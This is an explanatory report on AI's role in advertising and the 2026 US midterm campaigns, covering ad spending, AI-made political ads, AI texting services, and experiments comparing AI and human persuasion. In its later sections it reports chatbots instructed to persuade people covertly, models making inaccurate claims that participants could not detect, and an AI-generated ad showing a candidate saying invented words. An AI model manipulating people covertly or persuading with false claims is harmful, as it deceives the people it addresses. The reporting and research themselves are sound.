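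Advertisers keep some of the benefit, and how much depends on their size. A small business that could never afford an agency now gets a passable ad for almost nothing. A large advertiser that already had good ads gets slightly better ones and pays more to show them. If AI raises its click rate by 6.7 percent, as in the Meta experiment, while the price of showing an ad rises 12 percent, each click costs 5 percent more than before.

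The platforms aren't keeping all the money as profit either. Meta's revenue rose 28 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but its costs rose 55 percent and its operating profit fell 8 percent. It expected to invest $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, a forecast it had raised partly because memory chips cost more. Some of the money advertisers once paid to copywriters and film crews probably now goes to data centers.

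## Have political campaigns bought more persuasion?

Political advertisers spent a record $12.06 billion on the 2025–26 elections, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). AI probably had little to do with the record. The total covers airtime and ad space, which AI doesn't make cheaper, and the ads known to be AI-made account for about 1.5 percent of it. There is much less evidence on whether voters received more messages for the money.

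### Where the $12 billion went

The figures come from AdImpact, which tracks ads on television, radio, streaming services and the big online platforms. AdImpact (2026) counted $8.9 billion for the 2022 midterms and $11.2 billion for 2024, which included a presidential race. The 2025–26 cycle cost 36 percent more than the previous midterms and 8 percent more than 2024, making it the first midterm cycle to cost more than a presidential one. The margin over 2024 is small enough that another tally could put 2024 ahead. EMARKETER's *US Political Ad Spending 2026* forecast only that midterm spending would approach presidential highs.

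The table compares AdImpact's June forecast with the final figures from *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). Downballot races are those below Congress and governor, excluding state legislatures.

| Type of race | June forecast ($ billions) | Final ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Downballot | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Governor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| US House | 2.0 | 2.4 |
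| Everything else, mostly state legislatures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 11.6 | 12.06 |

House ad spending was surprisingly high. AdImpact had cut its $2.2 billion forecast because redistricting left 28 races less competitive, but advertisers spent more than the original forecast.

If the entry model is right, cheaper ad-making should bring in new advertisers, especially in small races, where making the ad is a large part of a campaign's bill. But spending on downballot and state legislative races grew only about 15 percent between 2022 and 2026, while Senate spending grew 48 percent. This is evidence against the idea that AI caused the record spending. New advertisers may still have appeared, because a school board candidate who spends $300 on Facebook is too small to show up in a $12 billion total. AdImpact's totals also leave out texts and emails.

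Republican campaigns, party committees and allied groups spent $5.51 billion, 27 percent more than in 2024, while Democratic spending fell 4 percent to $5.11 billion. Spending by Republican candidates, including what parties spent in coordination with them, rose about 40 percent to $2.26 billion. Republican-aligned issue groups spent more, $3.25 billion, and Greenwood credits them with driving the growth. But if both percentages compare 2026 with 2024, candidates and coordinated party spending accounted for about $650 million of the $1.17 billion increase, and the groups for about $520 million.

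Broadcast and cable television's share of political ad spending fell from nearly 72 percent in the 2022 cycle to about 61 percent in this one through October 28, according to The Wrap, quoted in Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026). Streaming more than doubled and overtook cable. In June, AdImpact expected $5.6 billion of the cycle's spending to go to broadcast television, $2.7 billion to streaming, and $1.6 billion to Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X combined.

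If broadcast and cable kept their combined 61 percent share until Election Day, they received about $7.4 billion, compared with $6.4 billion in 2022. That is a 15 percent rise, but consumer prices rose by more than 10 percent over the same four years, so television spending grew little after inflation. Spending on everything else nearly doubled, from about $2.5 billion to $4.7 billion.

### How many ads ran

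For broadcast television, researchers can count ads as well as dollars. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that has tracked political ads since 2010, records each time an ad airs on a broadcast station. Its directors published the counts for the last midterms in a paper by Franz, Ridout and Fowler (2023), *Television Advertising in the 2022 Midterms*:

| Broadcast airings (millions) | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
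|---|---|---|---|
| US House | 1.32 | 1.41 | +7% |
| US Senate | 1.33 | 1.58 | +19% |
| Governor | 1.69 | 1.83 | +8% |
| Total | 4.34 | 4.82 | +11% |

Spending more than doubled over the same four years, from roughly $4 billion in 2018 to $8.9 billion in 2022. The 2018 figure is an estimate based on Greenwood's report that the 2026 total was about three times the 2018 one. The two measures don't cover the same things, since AdImpact's total includes streaming, online ads and local races. Even so, spending would have been a poor guide to how many ads voters saw on broadcast television.

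AI could not have caused any of that growth, because ChatGPT came out three weeks after the 2022 election. Spending rose by about 120 percent in the four years before campaigns had chatbots and by 36 percent in the four years after. If cheaper messages were increasing political spending, one would expect it to have grown faster after chatbots arrived.

The 2024 airing counts weren't unusual either. *Understanding the Message(s)* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2025) found that House airings set a record but were only slightly above those in other cycles since 2018. Senate airings were the second highest since 2012, behind 2020, when the pandemic kept candidates from campaigning in person. The presidential race had fewer airings than in 2012 or 2020.

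Published counts for 2026 cover only parts of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project counted about 1.7 million broadcast ad airings in House, Senate and governor's races between January 2025 and mid-June 2026. Its count for the 2022 cycle had passed two million by August 11. Matching that would have taken about 5,200 airings a day over the eight weeks from mid-June. Senate races alone averaged 19,000 a day in early October, so 2026 probably matched 2022 and may have exceeded it. A full count for 2026, like the one the project published three months after the 2022 election, would show whether it did.

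A count of ad airings would settle the question only for broadcast television. Broadcast and cable now account for less than half of the time people spend watching television, so each airing reaches fewer viewers than it used to. Streaming services show ads to one household at a time, and Ridout and colleagues say there is no comprehensive way to track those ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming* reported that streaming had taken nearly 30 percent of ad spending by the middle of May 2026. The best measure of ad volume therefore covers a shrinking part of what campaigns buy.

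Counting the separate ads campaigns make would test AI's effect more directly, because making an ad is the step that AI makes cheaper. AdImpact has cataloged more than 1.8 million ads from all kinds of advertisers, so it could presumably count the political ones for each election cycle. If the number of separate ads has grown while airings have stayed level, campaigns are using AI as Facebook advertisers do, to run more versions in the same amount of space.

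### Outside groups pay more for the same ad

A million dollars buys a different number of ads depending on who spends it. In the weeks before an election, federal law makes stations charge candidates their lowest rate, a right that outside groups don't have. The 2024 presidential race shows how large the difference can be. These figures, from Ridout and colleagues, cover ads that aired between July 22 and Election Day:

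| Sponsor | Ads aired | Cost ($ millions) | Cost per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris campaign | 327,287 | 254 | $777 |
| FF PAC and allies (for Harris) | 130,120 | 274 | $2,105 |
| Trump campaign | 309,233 | 217 | $701 |
| Make America Great Again Inc. (for Trump) | 118,676 | 191 | $1,606 |

FF PAC spent more than the Harris campaign and got fewer than half as many ads. Some of the gap may come from groups buying ads in more expensive cities or at better times of day.

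The same thing happened in the 2026 Senate races. In the two weeks to October 11, the pro-Republican side outspent the pro-Democratic side by 36 percent, $267 million to $196 million, but aired only 20 percent more broadcast ads, 146,000 to 122,000. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, explained in its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) that Republicans relied more on outside groups and so paid more per ad. The comparison is rough because the spending figures include streaming and online ads while the ad counts don't. Still, part of the record total went to higher prices rather than more ads.

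### Ads made with AI

The Wesleyan group also keeps a list of political ads that advertisers made wholly or partly with AI. It has grown quickly:

| Date | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | not reported | $187 million |

The May and September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October figures come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), which also reports that the Wesleyan group found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) credits the last figure to the fact-checking organization Poynter.

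Nearly all of the $187 million spent on AI ads went to the stations and platforms that ran them, and the AI itself may have cost a few hundred dollars an ad. The total also includes the full amount spent on each ad, however little AI the ad contains. According to Rogelberg, some advertisers used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a handshake, while others used it to show an opponent saying invented words. The total therefore doesn't measure how much campaigns spent on AI or how much they saved by using it.

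The list also misses some AI ads, as the Wesleyan group acknowledges. Its researchers find them by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for images that look artificial. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 69 percent of the ads on the September list had none. As AI video improves, people will spot fewer of these ads by eye, so the undercount will probably get worse.

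If a consultant has a chatbot draft a script and then films an actor reading it, nothing in the ad shows that AI helped write the words. The same is true of fundraising emails, texts, debate notes and rejected headlines. Of the main uses that consultants reported in the AAPC survey, only visuals are likely to end up on the Wesleyan list. If AI wrote the same share of the text in political scripts as in corporate press releases in 2024, between $2 billion and $3 billion of the 2026 airtime carried words that AI helped write.

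Republican campaigns and groups were behind 81 percent of the AI ads on the October list and 88 percent of the spending. Ridout attributes this to the party's friendlier view of the technology, which makes its voters less likely to mind. AI ads were too small a share of Republican spending to explain why the party's total rose by 27 percent while Democrats cut theirs. Even if Republicans accounted for 90 percent of the final $187 million spent on AI ads, that would be about $170 million, or 3 percent of their advertising spending.

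AI seems to have led campaigns to make some ads they would not otherwise have made. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender that Talarico never gave. Before AI, the campaign would have needed an actor or, more likely, would have settled for a quotation on the screen. The ad also prompted Talarico to release a video about it.

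### Texts that answer back

Texts and emails are the hardest campaign messages to count. *Political text messages* (Mesmer, 2026) reported on the day before the election that campaigns were sending record volumes of texts. That record is weak evidence of AI's effect, because campaigns turned heavily to texting in 2020, when the pandemic kept volunteers off doorsteps, and carrier fees make up nearly all the cost of a mass text however it is written.

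The quality of a campaign's phone list may matter more than who writes the text. The Wired reporter Dhruv Mehrotra received nearly 2,000 fundraising texts meant for someone else and traced them to "a labyrinth of politicians, data brokers, and shady tactics", as quoted in Political Wire's *The Center of America’s Political Spam Text Hell* (2026). At three cents a text, those messages cost campaigns about $60. One phone isn't a representative sample, but it shows how senders who pay so little per message stop caring who receives it. Researchers could measure the volume of campaign email more reliably by signing up to the same kinds of lists in every election cycle and counting what arrives.

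Software that carries on the conversation is new in 2026, though earlier attempts used the telephone. In December 2023, the campaign of Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for the US House in Pennsylvania, had an AI caller named Ashley phone likely primary voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that it had made thousands of calls. Ashley told people it was an AI tool and that the call was being recorded, answered questions about the platform in several languages, and offered a call from a human when it had no answer. Staff could read the transcripts to see which subjects came up.

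The texting systems work similarly. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over once the voter replies, Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos, which sells one such service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* contrasts this with the usual "big block of information followed by a link". The model draws on the candidate's website, past remarks and favorite talking points, and voters can text the number again until the campaign ends, according to Deseret News (2026). Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, says it answers within 30 seconds in any language.

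Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another seller of these systems, told NPR that his company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations with voters. He said 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten texts or more. Those rates would give between 12,500 and 50,000 long exchanges, which fits his total if he counts only those as conversations.

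The two and a half million messages would cost $75,000 at three cents each, or between $2.50 and $3.75 per conversation. That is about what Chen and colleagues paid to find people through Facebook ads, and slightly less than the $4 a conversation costs with a paid canvasser in the earlier example. The reply figures come from a salesman, and people who reply to political texts are unlikely to be typical voters.

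The market is also still small. Convos worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. It had reached about half that number when NPR spoke to Carroll. By comparison, congressional races alone have several hundred nominees. Sellers say clients don't like to be named, partly because they are unsure how voters will react, so more campaigns may be buying these services than the public examples suggest.

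These systems mostly don't replace paid workers. Volunteers have done much of the back-and-forth texting in American campaigns, and Carroll describes his product as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". If a campaign had too few volunteers to answer replies, AI adds conversations that would not have happened. Otherwise, it replaces unpaid work, which was never included in employment figures.

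People in the industry disagree about whether campaigns should use generative AI to text voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, even with a disclaimer. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose the bot in their first message. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive campaigns, worries that users will coax a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns says political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI won't rescue a channel "that people already hate". A Cleveland woman told NPR she was getting up to five political texts a day.

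AI can also let a campaign send more versions of a message without sending more messages. Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* reports that David Kloiber, a Democrat running for Congress in Kentucky, sent tens of thousands of voters letters that AI had tailored to their work, neighborhood and voting history. One recipient's letter mentioned both Euripides, whom she translates, and the book charity she runs. At ten minutes a letter, a writer would have needed more than 3,000 hours to produce 20,000 of them, and no campaign would have paid for that. Kloiber's letters therefore didn't put a writer out of work, and they cost as much to mail as the same number of identical letters.

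### What else pushed spending up

Greenwood links the surge in Republican candidate and coordinated spending to a Supreme Court decision. Until the summer of 2026, federal law limited how much a party could spend on ads it planned with its candidate. The Court struck down those limits in a case brought by the Republicans' Senate campaign committee.

The ruling can't explain much of the total. In June, AdImpact expected the cycle to cost $11.6 billion, and the final figure was only about $460 million higher. Unless AdImpact's forecast had allowed for the ruling, that is roughly the most the ruling could have added. House and governor's races together exceeded the forecast by more than that amount.

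Parties also seem to have used their new freedom sparingly in the largest races. The Texas Senate race drew more than $112 million in ads between September 8 and 27, and Paxton coordinated on only about $800,000 of it, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Outside groups paid for 82.5 percent of the total. In the following two weeks, the Senate races in Ohio, Texas and Michigan together drew $246 million. Subtracting candidate and outside-group spending leaves about $23 million, or 9 percent, which was presumably the parties' own and coordinated spending.

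The ruling may affect the number of ads more than the amount spent. If coordinated ads qualify for the candidate's rate, a party that moves a million dollars from an independent group into coordinated ads could get two or three times as many airings. Voters would then see more ads with no increase in spending, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Close races explain more of the rise in campaign spending than cheaper messages do. Fortune (2026) reports that AdImpact raised its Senate forecast from $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion between September 2025 and June 2026, while Democrats were increasing their spending in Republican-held states such as Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and North Carolina. The forecast for Ohio alone rose by $309 million. Seven states received nearly half of all the spending, and the Texas Senate race cost $600 million. This pattern fits the contest model, in which rivals' spending depends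 on the prize and the odds but not on the cost of a message.

A few very large budgets also made a difference. MAGA Inc., the fund associated with President Trump, had more than $400 million in the summer of 2026. Tom Steyer, a billionaire running for governor of California, provided most of the $44 million spent on ads for that race in two weeks of May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. AI-written fundraising appeals can raise money from small donors, but they weren't the source of Steyer's fortune and probably had little effect on the large donations that fund outside groups.

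### Did campaigns spend their savings on airtime?

A company can keep what it saves on ads as profit, but a campaign has less reason to, because money left over on Election Day can't help win that election. One would therefore expect campaigns to spend whatever AI saves them on something else, most obviously airtime.

Any savings from AI so far are small. Suppose political advertisers, like companies, spend 15 cents on production for every 70 cents on media. The ads behind the $187 million figure would then have cost about $40 million to make. If AI cut that by 90 percent and campaigns spent all the savings on airtime, total spending would rise by $36 million, or 0.3 percent, compared with a rise of $3.2 billion between 2022 and 2026.

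Undetected AI use would make the savings larger. But even if AI had cut production costs by 90 percent on every political ad in 2026, the savings would have been about $2.3 billion, which is less than the increase since 2022. Real savings must have been far smaller, because campaigns were still filming most of their ads. AI could become a real source of extra airtime within a few election cycles, but it can't have produced the 2026 record.

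Media consultants may also keep the savings, since many of their firms charge a commission on airtime. If such a firm uses AI to make an ad for a tenth of the old cost but charges the same commission, the campaign has no extra money to spend. Schneier on Security's *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025) describes early campaign uses of AI as uninspiring, mostly a way to optimize the emails and texts that campaigns were already sending. This saves staff time, which may mean a smaller payroll or just a shorter working day.

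Campaign finance filings could show where the savings from AI go, because federal candidates have to report each payment and its purpose. A researcher could compare how candidates who ran in both 2022 and 2026 divided their budgets among consultants, production, staff and media in each race. If the share for media rose most among campaigns that used AI heavily, they spent their savings on airtime. If that share stayed flat while consultants' fees held up, the savings went to the firms that make the ads.

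## Are AI messages and conversations as persuasive as human ones?

In text conversations, AI models now change more minds than skilled people do, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. For single messages such as ads or appeals, AI has roughly matched human writers, though most of those tests used models from 2022 to 2024. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to read a message or chat.

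### How a persuasion experiment works

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, used the standard design. In November and December 2022, they asked Americans to rate their support for a policy, such as a ban on smoking in public, from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the models OpenAI offered at the time, a message by an ordinary person, or, in the control group, something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. Then everyone rated the policy again.

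People are assigned to the groups at random, so the groups are alike on average before anyone reads anything. The control group is needed because people's answers can shift between two surveys even without the message. If support rises from 60 to 65 among people who read the message and from 60 to 61 in the control group, the message had an effect of 4 points, not 5.

Asking people to rate their opinion beforehand as well as afterward greatly reduces the number of participants an experiment needs. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and the true effect is 3 points, researchers who asked only afterward would need about 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.9, asking both times multiplies that number by 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so about 300 people per group are enough. Bai and colleagues' first study had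 groups of roughly that size.

### Single messages

The effects were small, and the AI and human messages did about equally well:

| Rise in support compared with the control group (points) | GPT message | Message by an ordinary person | Best of five GPT messages, as chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A third study tested GPT messages on a carbon tax and three other policies, with no human-written messages for comparison. The messages raised support by 3.2 points. About 94 percent of the people who read a GPT message on assault weapons thought a human had written it. They found its author more logical and better informed than the human writers, but less original.

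"About equal" is an imprecise finding. On the smoking ban, the data fit anything from a human lead of 1.6 points to an AI lead of 2.1, which is more than half the size of the whole effect. The human writers were also amateurs, so the result is weak evidence about professional copywriters. Letting a person pick the best of five drafts added about one point on average, and that gain could be chance. Wojtowicz's theory suggests that copywriters earn their fee by searching for the right message, but here personal judgment alone didn't find a much better one among five.

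Older research on cruder AI found similar results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomized experiments, in which AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behavior equally well, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations. On a scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is 0.6 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. Results varied across the studies far more than chance would explain. The studies used models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 and mixed short vaccine messages with live debates, so the average is a poor guide to any particular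 use. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before the strongest evidence came out.

### Personalized messages

AI makes it cheap to write a different appeal for every recipient, as Kloiber did with his letters in Kentucky. This can change more minds only if people respond differently to the same message. If a message about jobs works best on everyone, writing a separate one for each voter gains nothing. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that scholars dispute how much people's responses differ.

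Studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to the recipient makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages that AI matched to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better than generic ones, with later work that found only small gains. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a review of the field by Matz and the marketing professor Jake Teeny, who conclude that individualized messages generally do better. They add that most studies have matched messages to a single personality trait, so little is known about matching several at once.

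*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of personalized AI persuasion, in chats about British politics. Giving the models information about the person they were chatting with, such as age, party and reasons for holding a view, raised the persuasive effect by 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than a point. Personalizing may matter less in a conversation than in an ad, because the model can respond to whatever the person says and needs less information in advance.

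### Telling people that AI wrote it

The best evidence suggests that people don't discount AI messages. If they did, disclosure rules such as those in California and North Dakota would make AI persuasion less effective. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favor of a policy such as letting colleges pay athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

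About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Messages with the AI label did one point worse than those with the human label and almost exactly as well as those with no label, and both differences could be due to chance. Older people were an exception, responding about 3 points more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

Support rose by 9.7 points on average in Gallegos and colleagues' study. That figure isn't comparable to the 2 to 4 points in Bai and colleagues' study, because Gallegos and colleagues had no control group that read an irrelevant text. They also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions.

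Some earlier studies found that people respond less favorably to messages from AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. In another, people preferred vaccine messages from health authorities to those from AI. But people can dislike a source and still change their minds. In a third study, readers rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to follow its advice.

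A reputation for bias may reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than an AI label does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three replies to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it was less successful with people who had reason to think it was politically biased. A campaign's chatbot is openly partisan, so it may be less persuasive for a similar reason.

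### Ads judged by clicks and purchases

Outside surveys, the usual test of an ad is whether people click on it. Ju and Aral's test on X found no clear difference between AI-aided and human ads, and Meta's experiment only compared two AI models with each other.

The test on X didn't need a control group, because Ju and Aral gave each ad its own link to the report it advertised, so nobody could have arrived without seeing the ad. However, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) explains that the researchers ran the 2,000 ads in 400 campaigns covering separate areas, with five ads competing in each, and X's software decided which users saw which ad. If it showed one ad to people who click more often, that ad would look better than it was. The researchers could therefore measure how an ad performs on X, including the effect of the software's choices, but not how persuasive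 it is by itself.

Survey tests avoid this problem but are somewhat less realistic. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) showed people pairs of AI and human ads aimed at different personality types and asked them to choose. The choices split almost evenly, with 51.1 percent for the AI ads and 48.9 percent for the human ads.

Clicks also say little about purchases. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to a real sale by letting 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book to keep. They randomly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways:

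| How the store promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| At the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with no label | 61.2% |

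Choosing at random would give a share of 20 percent. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The label again had little effect.

In an experiment comparing a persuasive chatbot with a search page, people chose a book and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The chatbot changed which book people chose without making them want a book more, so one publisher's gain was another's loss. The chatbot beat the search page, but with no human salesperson in the experiment, we can't tell whether it would beat a good bookseller.

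### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults chat with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total. People could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average.

A conversation did better than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. This disagrees with the finding by Argyle and colleagues that interaction added nothing clear. The larger study could detect smaller differences, and its design let people talk for up to ten turns. The gains from changing the model or its instructions were:

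| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Switching from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the March 2025 version | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

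The method in the third row matters most for who can afford a persuasive chatbot. It raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model had learned from 56,283 conversations in which the researchers knew how far each person's opinion had moved. So a small organization doesn't need the best model, but it needs a great many people to test replies on, which again favors large senders.

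Greater persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. The errors seem to be a side effect of making many claims. When the researchers told a model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Chats about presidential candidates

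Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans chat, before the 2024 US election, with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, the pro-Harris bot moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters a little over two points toward Trump.

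David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially larger than one would expect from campaign ads. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* puts the pro-Harris bot's effect at about four times that of ads in 2016 and 2020. The comparison is between people who had agreed to chat and people who saw an ad, so some of the gap may come from differences in attention.

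Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved opinions by around ten points in Canada and Poland, where about 3,600 people took part. The effect was smaller in the US, perhaps because Americans had firmer views of Harris and Trump. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the bots worked better on people who initially opposed their candidate, and that facts persuaded people more than talk about the candidate's personality. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The study didn't compare the bots with human persuaders.

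### AI against expert persuaders

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, thought that AI might have little effect because it might not improve on the best human messages. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that a model was more persuasive than people who stood to earn a bonus for persuading others, but those people were online survey workers, not professional persuaders.

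Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested skilled persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions and had a text chat with a person or an AI, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. Then everyone rated the position again. The AI models, which came from four companies, raised agreement by about 12.9 points compared with the control group:

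| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation and hourly pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None, £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of practice, £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice, £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight paid hours of research, £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 paid hours of research, £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

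The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks to change strangers' minds. The debaters, who chose the ten issues, included four world champions. Most groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, in case a few were much better than average. None of the 275 beat the AI, and the best was 4 points behind it. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human.

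The debaters trained for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. It showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their average effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

Slowing the AI down did close the gap. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, some of the AI models had to wait about 92 seconds and write messages of about the debaters' length. Models follow length limits loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

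next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

The researchers adjusted the model's target length as they collected data, so that its overall average would match the length they wanted. If they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of the data, the next target was (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points.

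The experiment's rules may have held the human persuaders back, since nobody could copy and paste and the humans couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff who answer texts often have prepared answers to paste in, and allowing this might have narrowed the gap. The canvassers normally work face to face, where their manner may help them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that talking in person would change much, since other recent studies found that political videos persuade only slightly better than text. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend's message might work far better.

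### Facts per conversation

The length limits cut the number of factual claims (statements that someone could check) the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasion between humans and AI.

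The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Making more claims might be more persuasive because each one persuades a little, because one of them is more likely to matter to the listener, or because people take a long list of reasons as a sign of a strong case.

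The number of claims may explain why AI is more persuasive than people when it can write without limits, but it doesn't fully explain persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. The debaters' claims must therefore have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have had some other skill that the count doesn't measure.

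A logarithmic relationship also means diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, so adding another 4.2 would take roughly 114 claims in total, or about eight a minute in a 14-minute conversation. The AI already wrote around 1,900 words per conversation, about seven times as many as the coached debaters, and reading speed limits how much more people can take in.

AI may have a different advantage when the position is false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared AI advisers with human ones, though the AI messages were roughly four times longer. The human advisers did worst when they argued for false claims they didn't believe. People also became more willing to follow an AI that had been helpful before, which was not true of human advisers. Ninety-four percent of participants recognized the AI as an AI.

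### Getting people to act

Campaigns and charities often want people to act, and a message's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

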